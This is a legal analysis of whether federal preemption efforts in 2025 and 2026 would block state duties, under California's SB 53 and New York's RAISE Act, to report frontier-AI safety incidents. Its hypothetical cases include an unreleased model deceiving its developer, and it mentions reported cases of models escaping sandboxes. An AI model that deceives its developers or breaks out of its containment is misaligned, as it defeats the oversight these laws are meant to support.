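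Section 43201 of the bill, in the official text from the U.S. Congress, would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". It defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which plainly includes a frontier model. The bill then listed what states could go on enforcing:

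- Laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, zoning, "reporting procedures" and the like in a way that helps people adopt it.
- Laws that impose no "substantive" requirement on AI models or systems, whether it concerns design, performance, data handling, "documentation", civil liability, taxes or fees, or is some "other requirement". A state could still impose such a requirement if it came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same manner.
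- Laws that charge no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.
- Any provision of a law, to the extent that violating it "carries a criminal penalty".

The ban covered only enforcement. SB 53 would have remained law, and developers could have kept sending reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general could not have sued a developer that stopped. The moratorium would have changed very little for a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, because the penalties in the two state laws do not apply to it.

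### The model or its developer

A state defending its reporting duty would probably start with the bill's wording, which bars states from regulating models and systems. A model is software, and telling the state that thieves copied its weights and someone got hurt doesn't change the software or stop the developer from training, using or selling it. On this view, the duty governs only the company's dealings with a state office. If Congress had wanted to reach further, it could have barred laws regulating AI developers, or laws that "relate to" AI.

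But no law binds software, so a rule that a model must refuse to help make nerve agents is a rule for the company that trains it. If duties on developers never counted as regulating models, the moratorium would have blocked nothing. The state therefore has to argue more narrowly that a law regulates a model only when it affects how someone may build or use the model, or what the model may do. A duty to report an incident falls outside that definition because a developer can comply without changing its safeguards.

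The exceptions make it hard to attribute that line to Congress, sensible as it would be. They refer to taxation and civil liability requirements "on" AI models. A model cannot pay a tax or be held liable, so whoever drafted the list seems to have used "on artificial intelligence models" as shorthand for "on the businesses that make or use them". The bill also would not have let states tax AI models specially, even though a tax leaves a company free to build whatever model it likes. If a duty to pay the state because of a model counts as regulation, it is hard to explain why a duty to inform the state because of a model does not.

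Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that a court could read the ban expansively, to include laws regulating AI developers, applications and outputs. Haykel also considered a narrow reading, under which the ban would apply only to laws with AI in the title or as their main focus, but thought it conflicted with the ban's plain meaning. The narrow reading would not exempt California's and New York's laws, because they deal only with AI.

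Courts treated reporting duties as regulation in the Vermont health data case and the California railyard case, but in each case what was being regulated was an activity (benefit plans in one, rail transportation in the other). A judge would still have to decide whether "regulating" a piece of software covers as much as regulating an activity.

### "Otherwise regulating"

The bill's first version, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated May 11, barred states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. House Republicans added "limiting" and "restricting" before the floor vote, along with the reference to interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual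 abuse material, which explains the criminal exception but not the added verbs.

A state could argue that "otherwise regulating" covers only measures that hold AI back, as limiting and restricting do. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. On that reading, the phrase would cover requiring a license or a safeguard, but not requiring a company to file a report after an incident.

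The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a prosecution over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. A federal statute makes it a crime to tamper with records for use in an official proceeding, or to "otherwise" obstruct the proceeding. The Court held, six to three, that the second part covers only conduct that impairs records, documents or other things used in the proceeding. If it covered every kind of obstruction, Congress would have had little reason to mention tampering with records. A state could likewise argue that if "regulating" includes every duty related to AI, the words "limiting" and "restricting" in the moratorium add nothing.

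A developer has decent replies. "Otherwise" can also mean "in any other way", which is roughly how the three dissenters in *Fischer* read it. *Fischer* was also a criminal case, in which the broad reading would have exposed people to long prison terms for minor conduct. Drafters of statutes often string near-synonyms together without meaning anything by it. And if the House had wanted to ban only state laws that hold AI back, it could have replaced "regulating" with the two new verbs. Instead it put those narrower verbs in front of "regulating" and kept all three.

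### Is a report a "substantive" requirement?

An exception normally removes something that a rule would otherwise cover. The bill spared laws that impose no "documentation" requirement, which suggests that its drafters saw such requirements as a form of regulation. It also spared laws that streamline "reporting procedures", and there would be little need for that if reporting procedures never counted as regulation. States could not use this exception for a new duty to file reports, because such a duty does not streamline reporting procedures.

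This inference is weaker than it looks. The same list spared laws that remove legal obstacles to AI. A law repealing a restriction on AI is not "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" it, so the drafters must have included that item just to reassure people. The bill labels the whole list a "rule of construction", a heading that drafters often use for such reassurance. The mention of reporting procedures may also be there only to reassure.

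The word "substantive" gives states another argument. Lawyers commonly contrast substantive rules with procedural ones, and filling in a form sounds procedural. An adjective at the start of a list usually applies to every item, so the catch-all would mean "other *substantive* requirement". If a four-item incident report is not a substantive requirement, the exception could protect it from preemption even if a court thought it regulated AI models.

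But the list also includes "documentation." If paperwork could never be substantive, a "substantive documentation requirement" could not exist, and including the word would have been pointless. So "substantive" more likely separates real obligations from formalities. A duty to tell the state that a model has deceived its developer, with a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so, is hard to call a formality. Providing the basic facts in the RAISE Act's disclosure statement might be one, although the ban on operating without that statement is not.

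The states might do better to argue that an incident report is not "documentation". In AI policy the word usually refers to records that describe a model, such as its training data or test results, while an incident report describes an event. A court that accepted this would still have to decide whether the reporting duty was an "other requirement", but the duty would no longer fall under an item expressly listed. The internal-use summary would still be exposed to preemption, because it summarizes a company's assessments of its own models, which are documentation by almost any definition.

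### Problems with the exceptions

The analysis above assumes that a state can rely on the "substantive" exception by itself, but the House text, read literally, does not allow this. It uses "and" to join the items covering purpose, substantive requirements and fees, so a law would have to satisfy all of them. An incident reporting duty would fail the purpose item because it is not meant to help people adopt AI.

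So would an ordinary consumer fraud statute, and the moratorium's supporters clearly did not intend that. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a hearing that states could still apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically, according to the IAPP. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the exception for general laws "crucial" and treated it as independent of the others. A judge might well follow the supporters' understanding to avoid an absurd result, but the states' argument about "substantive" depends on the judge doing so.

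Even then, the exception covers only a "law or regulation" that imposes no substantive requirement, and SB 53 as a whole imposes some, including the framework duty. Only the exception for criminal penalties refers to a "provision" of a law. A developer could argue that the House chose these words deliberately, so that one substantive requirement anywhere in SB 53 would disqualify the whole law from the exception. Courts usually examine state laws provision by provision in preemption cases, as the Supreme Court did with Washington's tanker rules, which favors the states. California could also remove the doubt by reenacting its reporting duty as a separate statute.

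The exception for generally applicable laws does not cover either state's reporting duty, because it requires the state to impose the same requirement "in the same manner" on non-AI systems that perform comparable functions. Both duties bind only frontier developers. By contrast, a state law that requires all businesses to notify people when hackers take their personal data would still apply if the thieves who copied a model's weights also took customer records. But the notice would be about the customer records and might not mention the weights.

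The exception for criminal penalties would not have covered the duties as they stand, because the penalties for failing to report are civil in both states. But either legislature could have made a knowing failure to report a misdemeanor. Because the exception had no test of purpose or substance, this would have been the safest way to preserve a reporting duty under the House bill. The bill was meant to lighten the burden on AI companies, but the exception would have given states a reason to threaten the companies' staff with prosecution over late reports.

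### Models that never leave the company

A state might avoid these arguments if the developer had never released the model. The House text applied to models and systems "entered into interstate commerce", and a model used only by its developer's staff arguably has not entered commerce at all. Haykel's paper gave weight to this phrase, concluding that California and New Hampshire laws on government agencies' own use of AI would probably survive because they did not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce.

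The wording also helps the states. In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court explained that Congress uses "affecting commerce" to signal the full extent of its power, and that phrases like "in commerce" usually reach less. "Entered into" resembles the narrower phrases. An unreleased model that writes half of a company's code surely affects interstate commerce, but that does not mean the model has entered it.

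A developer would reply that the model has crossed state lines even though nobody has sold it. The company may have trained it in a Texas data center, stored a copy in Virginia and given access to employees in San Francisco. This argument is reasonable for a large company with sites in many states, but weak for a startup that does everything in one building. The developer could add that the bill barred states from enforcing certain *laws*, regardless of the situation. Because SB 53 regulates both released and unreleased models, a strict reader could conclude that it is a law regulating models in interstate commerce and that California could not enforce it against anyone. A judge would more likely let the state enforce it for models outside the ban, but the bill's text does not require that.

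The argument about commerce applies to more than reporting. If it succeeds, a state could also enforce conduct rules for unreleased models, including a developer's promises to protect the models' weights from theft.

### The three test incidents

In the chemical attack, the developer had released the model, so the state could not rely on the commerce argument. It would have to persuade a court that a report neither limits nor restricts a model, or that a report is not a substantive requirement. The text gives some support for both claims but more against them, so the developer would probably win. The bill had no exception for emergencies, so the emergency notice required when more deaths were imminent would depend on the same words. A judge would be reluctant to excuse a company that knew of a second attack and kept quiet, but would need some basis in the text to rule against it. Prosecutors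 could still seek the developer's records, since murder laws are general and carry criminal penalties.

The state has its best case with the hidden deception, because it could argue that the ban doesn't cover the unreleased model at all. If that argument failed, it could still make its others. The result might depend on facts such as where the company keeps its servers.

In the weight theft, the thieves copied the model before the developer released it. But they may have taken it across a state line or sold it, and the bill does not specify who must do the "entering". The timing also works against the state, because the developer may have released the model by the time an injury triggers the duty to report.

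By comparison, a state that enforces the framework duty is limiting when a company may release a model and holding the model to a design or performance requirement. It would do so, for example, if it penalized the developer in the chemical attack for releasing the model without the safeguards that its framework promised. This is true even though the company wrote the promise itself, because state law makes the promise binding.

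| | Chemical attack | Hidden deception | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Probably blocked | Could go either way | Probably blocked if the developer has since released the model, otherwise uncertain |
| Emergency notice | Probably blocked, if one is due | Not due | Same as the incident report, if one is due |
| Framework duty | Almost certainly blocked | Blocked, unless the model is outside interstate commerce | Blocked, unless the model is outside interstate commerce |

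So the House wording distinguished only slightly between the two kinds of duty. A state could make two arguments for the incident-reporting duty that it could not make for the framework duty, but a court could reject both on a reasonable reading of the text.

### What analysts said about frontier bills

The 2025 debate gave little attention to this difference. Haykel wrote that the House and Senate proposals would both curb "comprehensive legislation imposing design, documentation, or performance requirements on leading-edge frontier AI", citing SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. Haykel grouped documentation with design and performance, and did not consider whether a duty to report incidents might survive separately.

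Haykel came closer to the question when discussing two laws that don't specifically address frontier AI. An Illinois law requires employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, and a Utah law requires certain disclosures when consumers deal with generative AI. The paper rated both laws as likely to be void under the moratorium, partly because of these disclosure duties. This is some evidence that a well-informed reader saw a duty to disclose information as regulation. But the Illinois law also prohibits discriminatory uses of AI, and the Utah law creates civil liability, so Haykel never had to decide whether disclosure alone was enough. Both laws also govern what a business must tell people while using AI on them, which is closer to controlling the use of AI than requiring a confidential report to the state afterwards.

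Each camp had reasons to read the ban as it did. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the proposals overbroad, and a long list of state laws they would block supported that argument. Supporters had to calm worries about fraud and child safety, so they stressed how much state law would survive. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warned of a patchwork of rules from more than 1,000 pending AI measures, but also wrote that states could still pass new "technology-neutral" ones. That reassurance does not help SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a law about frontier models is not technology-neutral.

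### The Senate versions

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, replaced the outright ban with a condition on federal money. Its June 5 text, published in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), would have denied broadband funding to states that regulated AI. The condition first applied to a $42 billion broadband program, but a later draft limited it to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to MLex, a regulatory news service, a version tied to funding satisfied the Senate's Byrd rule, which keeps provisions with no real connection to the budget out of bills like H.R. 1.

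The Senate's funding condition changed the consequences of regulating AI more than it changed the meaning of "regulate". Haykel noted that the Senate text was largely similar to the House's but dropped the exception for criminal penalties. A state that took the money would therefore have faced the same arguments about "otherwise regulating" and "substantive", and could no longer have saved its reporting duty by making failure to report a crime. If a state refused the money, it could have enforced any AI law it passed, including a duty to report incidents. California would hardly have based its decision on incident reports alone, because accepting the money would also have meant suspending its other AI laws.

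On June 29, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep, such as those on child safety and artists' voices and likenesses. Even those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argued that this test would probably defeat the laws it was meant to protect. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation, falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is likely disproportionate.

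An incident reporting duty would have fared worse under that test. Reporting four short items is not an undue burden by any ordinary measure, but the whole burden falls on AI developers, which makes it disproportionate on Arnold and Bullock's reading. The test would have applied only if a court first agreed that the duty was generally applicable. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took a more relaxed view, describing the compromise's new list as simply naming a few kinds of general law that the moratorium would exempt. On that reading, the list does not change the status of AI-specific reporting duties.

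Two smaller changes dealt with paperwork. The exception for streamlining now covered reporting procedures "related to the adoption or deployment" of AI, where the earlier text had covered only streamlining that helped people to adopt it. Arnold and Bullock thought this slightly broader but not very significant, and it would not have helped a state that was adding a reporting requirement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a statement from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, shows that the compromise also protected "any necessary documentation for enforcement" in its list of general laws. This resembles the reasoning that saved Michigan's tax returns, in which a reporting duty survives along with the law it serves. It also suggests that the drafters thought documentation needed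 an exemption, which is another reason to doubt that the ban left reporting alone.

Arnold and Bullock expected companies to be able to sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, and predicted a great deal of litigation over the burden test. Axios (2025) reported on July 1 that critics had objected to making states prove that their laws were not too burdensome, and that Blackburn's office had confirmed the compromise was off. Early that morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the moratorium from the bill. Blackburn sponsored the amendment with Cantwell, the Maine Republican Susan Collins and the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

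The size of the vote is not evidence of how Congress understood reporting duties. Blackburn objected out of concern for children and performers, and the senators rejected the whole provision without choosing between readings of it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4. In November, congressional Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Bullock (2025), writing before the text was public, thought it might resemble the moratorium the Senate had rejected.

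## How the state laws prepare for a federal reporting rule

The 2025 moratorium included no federal duty to report incidents, but a later federal law might. California planned for that possibility in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. His signing statement, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), presented the law as a blueprint, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". The law's equivalence provision lets developers follow a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. New York and Illinois later adopted versions of this provision.

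### Following the federal rule instead

As the California Legislature wrote it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the designated rule.
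3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting section, to the extent that it follows the federal rule.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it violates SB 53 as well.

The developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to filing with the state. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the test, for instance because a later administration weakens it.

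Cal OES "may" designate a federal rule but does not have to, so a company cannot count on this route even if Congress passes a suitable law. Cal OES could also designate a federal guidance document without any action by Congress. Such guidance is usually voluntary, but a developer that declared it would follow the designated document would violate California law whenever it didn't.

The statute does not define "substantially equivalent". A federal rule requiring a report within ten days would be stricter than California's 15-day deadline but much looser than New York's 72-hour deadline, so a developer might be able to use the federal report in California but not in New York. A federal rule with a two-day deadline that left out deception by a model would be harder to classify. Its deadline would be shorter than either state's, but an agency that took the equivalence test seriously should probably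 refuse to designate it because of the omission.

Cal OES would also have to check whether the federal rule requires an emergency notice. California's reporting section contains both the incident report and the 24-hour notice, and a developer on the federal route is treated as complying with the whole section "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. If the federal rule required no such notice, a developer might argue that it no longer had to warn California of an imminent second attack. The duty to file internal-use summaries is in a different section, and New York's equivalence provision likewise covers only incident reports and emergency notices. In both states, a developer that switched to a federal incident report would still have to file the summaries.

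The penalties are less clear than step four suggests. California can fine a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required by" the reporting section. A developer that never files the federal report fits that description. If a developer files on time but omits a detail that only the federal rule requires, it has violated the chapter but has arguably still reported the incident. The penalty provision covers only the failures it lists, so the state would probably have to argue that filing an incomplete report counts as failing to transmit "a compliant document", which is on the list.

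### New York's copies

Under SB 53, a designated federal rule need not require developers to report incidents to California, and no other provision requires a report to the state from developers who follow the federal route. In the hidden deception example, a developer could report only to a federal agency, and California would have to rely on that agency to share the information.

New York adopted the same procedure and closed this gap. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state office copies of its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". These copies could contain far more than New York's own four-item report, since the developer must send whatever the federal rule requires.

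California might get the information from New York. New York's office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. California's law expressly authorizes sharing only incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports. Arnold and Llerena found such limits confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information that matters to national security.

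### Would copies and penalties outlast a preemption clause?

New York would probably describe the copy duty as harmless, because the developer has already written the report and only has to add a recipient. The developer also chose the federal route when it could have filed the state's short report.

The argument about choice fails if federal law has displaced the state's own incident reporting requirement. The copy duty binds only developers "who comply with subdivision three" by meeting a federal standard, and subdivision three is where New York's reporting requirement appears. If New York can no longer enforce that subdivision, a developer has no reason to declare anything to the state. It can file the report that federal law requires and send New York nothing.

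New York could fix this by enacting a freestanding duty to send the state copies. That duty would survive if the federal rule were a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in force. It would be much less likely to survive under a clause like the one for medical devices, which bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, because sending a report to a second government is an addition even if it takes little effort. And if a court found that Congress had made a federal agency the only source of reporting duties, as the Supreme Court found for ships in *Locke*, even a state duty identical to the federal one would be preempted.

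The copy duty could be preempted even if sending a copy is easy. Vermont lost in *Gobeille* although the company holding the data seemed to have little trouble supplying it. Even without a preemption clause, a federal confidentiality rule could block the copy duty, for example by forbidding developers to show a report to anyone outside the federal government.

State penalties for breaking the federal rule are more likely to survive preemption. In *Stengel*, Arizona's liability for failing to file a federally required report survived because the state had added no duty of its own. California could make the same argument against a developer that hid a deception from the designated federal agency. The developer would cite *Buckman* to argue that federal law alone governs its dealings with a federal agency. California could answer that it is enforcing its own reporting duty, which existed before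 the federal one and which the developer chose to satisfy by following the federal rule.

But these penalties have the same weakness as the copy duty. A breach of the federal rule becomes a breach of state law only after the developer has declared its intent, and a developer that no longer feared the state's own reporting duty could withdraw the declaration. A state that wanted its penalties to last would have to make the federal rule binding under state law for every frontier developer, without requiring a declaration. Such a law would also fit a clause like the one for hazardous materials, which spares state rules that are substantively the same as federal ones. A 72-hour state report might not be close enough to the federal rule to qualify.

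None of this would help against a ban like the 2025 moratorium. With no federal reporting standard, a state has nothing to designate.

### "Regulation of frontier developers"

SB 53 ends with several uncodified provisions, which are law but are not part of California's codes. Under one of them, section 5(e), the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. California concedes very little here, because the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result anyway. The words "to the extent" slightly help the state, since they support removing only the preempted part and keeping the rest. New York's act has no counterpart to section 5(e), but its severability clause has a similar effect.

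Section 5(d) goes further and makes SB 53 give way where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If a defense contract forbade a company to disclose incidents involving a certain model, the company would not have to report those incidents under California law, even if Congress had preempted nothing. New York's law has no such exception.

Section 5(f) displaces local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that are "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in how they manage catastrophic risk. If San Francisco ordered AI companies to report critical safety incidents to city hall, California would surely want section 5(f) to block that order. A developer could ask why a duty to report counts as "regulation" when a city imposes it but not when the state does.

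California has two decent answers. First, the local clause covers rules "related to" regulation, a broader category than rules that regulate, so the state could block the city's order without calling it regulation. Second, the clause refers to regulating *developers*, while the 2025 House text barred states from regulating *models*, and California could cite its own statute as evidence that lawmakers distinguish the two. The second answer would hurt the state's case if the federal clause mentioned developers.

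The digest printed at the head of SB 53, a summary by the legislature's lawyers, opens with a less noticed sentence that is worse for the state: "Existing law generally regulates artificial intelligence, including by requiring" companies to post documentation about their training data. The lawyers thus gave a pure disclosure duty as an example of regulating AI. The digest is not part of the law, and judges don't have to rely on a state's wording to interpret what Congress meant by "regulate", but a developer would certainly cite the digest in its brief.

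Both sides could also cite the legislature's findings, one of which is that incident reporting allows "monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". If a federal clause barred states from regulating AI *development*, California could use this finding to show that its reports concern what happens afterwards. That argument would be strong for the chemical attack, which involves a released model, but weak for the hidden deception, which involves a model that has not been deployed. There, the developer could argue that a duty to report such internal incidents goes beyond the legislature's stated purpose.

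Another finding would help the state in all three test incidents if a court applied the presumption against preemption. It describes timely reports as essential for keeping public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", so that the government can monitor, assess and respond. But the finding also confirms that California wants the information for its own sake, so the state could not use the argument that saved Michigan's tax returns.

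### How New York changed its reporting duty

New York's legislature passed the first RAISE Act in 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its reporting duty was broader. An early print of the bill required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm, but nobody had to be hurt, so the weight theft could have been reportable on the day the developer learned of it. The print set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present amounts.

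Under the early print, reports went to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which had to show them to the attorney general on request. Under the final 2025 text, reports went to both the division and the attorney general, and there was no equivalence provision.

Hochul signed that text on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would soon replace much of it. New York governors often sign bills this way, and the agreed changes are called chapter amendments. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the changes included the $500 million revenue threshold, lower penalties and an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. In March 2026, Hochul signed the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it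 with one modeled on California's.

The rewrite had mixed effects on the law's exposure to preemption. The early print put the reporting duty in the same section as a ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 law has no such ban and puts the reporting duty in its own section, so a court could more easily strike down the framework duty while leaving the reporting duty in place.

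The change of recipient, by contrast, makes New York's reporting duty look more like regulation. A report to California's emergency services agency resembles a warning to the people who would respond to a disaster. New York's reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and whose new AI office can write rules and charge large frontier developers for its running costs. Reporting to such a body looks more like part of ongoing supervision, which is close to the ordinary meaning of regulation. The findings differ in the same way. California's refer to the government's ability to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", and New York's only to its ability to "monitor effectively". A court should care more about what the developer has to do than about who receives the report, but a judge who found the question close might take these differences into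 account.

The office's rulemaking power could make the reporting duty more like supervision. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the office consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of safety frameworks. Arnold and Llerena suggested a similar arrangement, in which a developer might send a minimal notice during an emergency and a fuller account later.

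Such reports would be much more useful than four short items, but more vulnerable to preemption. Washington's tanker rule, which the Supreme Court held preempted in *Locke*, also required causes and remedies. The Court did not base its decision on that requirement, but a developer could argue that explaining its safeguards to a regulator after every incident is a step toward needing the regulator's approval for them.

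Follow-up reports might also fall outside the equivalence provision. A developer that uses the federal route satisfies only subdivision three, and a rule adopted under the separate rulemaking power would not be part of that subdivision. New York could therefore accept the federal report, receive its copy and still require follow-up reports. A company could object that the office may only "consider" additional requirements, and that this wording does not clearly give it the power to impose them.

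California gave Cal OES no comparable power. The only regulations SB 53 mentions are those designating federal rules. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. Its recommendations must align with any definitions in federal law, so far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. They take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on what should count as a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

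### The record by early December 2026

After 11 months of SB 53, no developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report. Developers may have filed reports through the Cal OES portal, which is open, but the reports are confidential and the office has published no count.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing on the Hugging Face hack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. The first official evidence on compliance should come from an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The state's tracker, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the report as due on January 1, 2027, and shows no filing so far.

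The public learned about this year's incidents from the companies themselves. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. None of these incidents triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that nobody in government can say how many other companies have had such an incident and not disclosed it.

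California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. If he relies on general investigative powers, many preemption clauses aimed at AI laws would not stop him. But he could open the case only because the companies involved had publicly disclosed the hack.

Neither California nor New York has publicly designated a federal reporting rule, so the equivalence provisions remain untested. New York's reporting duty has not yet begun. Its office opened an online portal on November 10, where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), a blog post that cites the governor's announcement. No additional reporting rules from the office are publicly known, and its first annual report is due in January 2028.

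Illinois joined the other two states in July 2026 with SB 315. The engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same four kinds of incident. It requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It delays the framework duty and annual audits until January 2028 but sets no separate start date for incident reports. The first state report on incidents is due by January 2029.

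Illinois also changed the first step of the equivalence procedure. Its agency "shall" designate one or more federal rules that meet the test, whereas the California and New York offices "may" do so. If Congress created a reporting rule as strict as the state's, a developer could therefore insist that Illinois designate it but could only request designation in the other two states.

A company could soon have to report a single serious incident to four offices in three states. Developers will cite this as the kind of duplication that worried the Court in *Gobeille*. The burden is still small, because the definitions are identical and the company could send much the same short statement to each office, but it would grow if the states' requirements began to diverge.

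California may be the first state to expand incident reporting. On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to do this. The same package would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these recommendations is law yet. If the legislature puts them all in one statute, a developer challenging the reporting duty could cite the shutdown orders to argue that the whole statute regulates AI development. Passing the reporting changes as a separate bill would remove that argument.

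## The December 2025 executive order and the proposed federal reporting standard

Five months after the Senate removed the moratorium from H.R. 1, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), directs federal officials to challenge such laws in court, withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, and draft a national standard for Congress. Unlike the moratorium, the order addresses reporting directly. One section directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Another directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution.

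The order did not displace any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president's instructions to officials are none of these. President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow a World Court ruling about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could refuse, because neither a treaty nor an act of Congress gave the president power to make it comply. Trump's order cites no statute that lets a president override state AI laws, and under its last section, it creates no right that a party could enforce against the government. A developer that missed California's 15-day deadline could not use the order as a defense.

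Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the same point days after the signing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that a president lacks authority "to 'eliminate' state laws". Any legal effect on incident reports must therefore come from a court or from an agency with its own authority.

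### Could the FCC set the standard?

The order calls only for an FCC proceeding on whether to adopt a standard, and it does not define "reporting and disclosure". The phrase could mean incident reports or published descriptions of a model and its safety tests. If the FCC validly required incident reports, its rule could displace state law just as a statute can. The FCC might also make itself the only recipient of those reports, as the Coast Guard was for ship casualties in *Locke*. A strict enough federal rule could also be acceptable to California and New York, which could designate it under their equivalence provisions.

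All of this assumes that the FCC has authority to regulate AI developers, but it is hard to find a statute that grants it. The Communications Act covers telephone carriers, broadcasters, cable systems and the like. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported in September, before the order, that FCC chair Brendan Carr was exploring whether the agency could block "heavy handed" state AI rules, and that experts doubted it could. That month, the FCC raised the idea in an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks.

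The provision at issue was Section 253 of the Act, which lets the FCC preempt state requirements that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, or have that effect. A phone company that runs its network with AI could conceivably argue that a state AI law keeps it from offering service, but requiring a frontier developer to tell Cal OES about a stolen model stops nobody from providing telecommunications. More than 20 attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, opposed FCC preemption of state AI laws in December 2025. They wrote that none of the state AI laws they described was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. They also warned that the FCC's theory would let it regulate "the entire economy, from self-driving cars to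 the practice of law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

The FCC's better argument is that a chatbot is an "information service", which the Act defines as offering a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information "via telecommunications". That describes an online chatbot fairly well. But the FCC would gain very little power from this classification, because it cannot regulate information services the way it regulates phone companies and can act on them only where another part of the Act supports it. The definition would not cover the hidden deception, since a model that only the developer's staff can use is not a service offered to the public.

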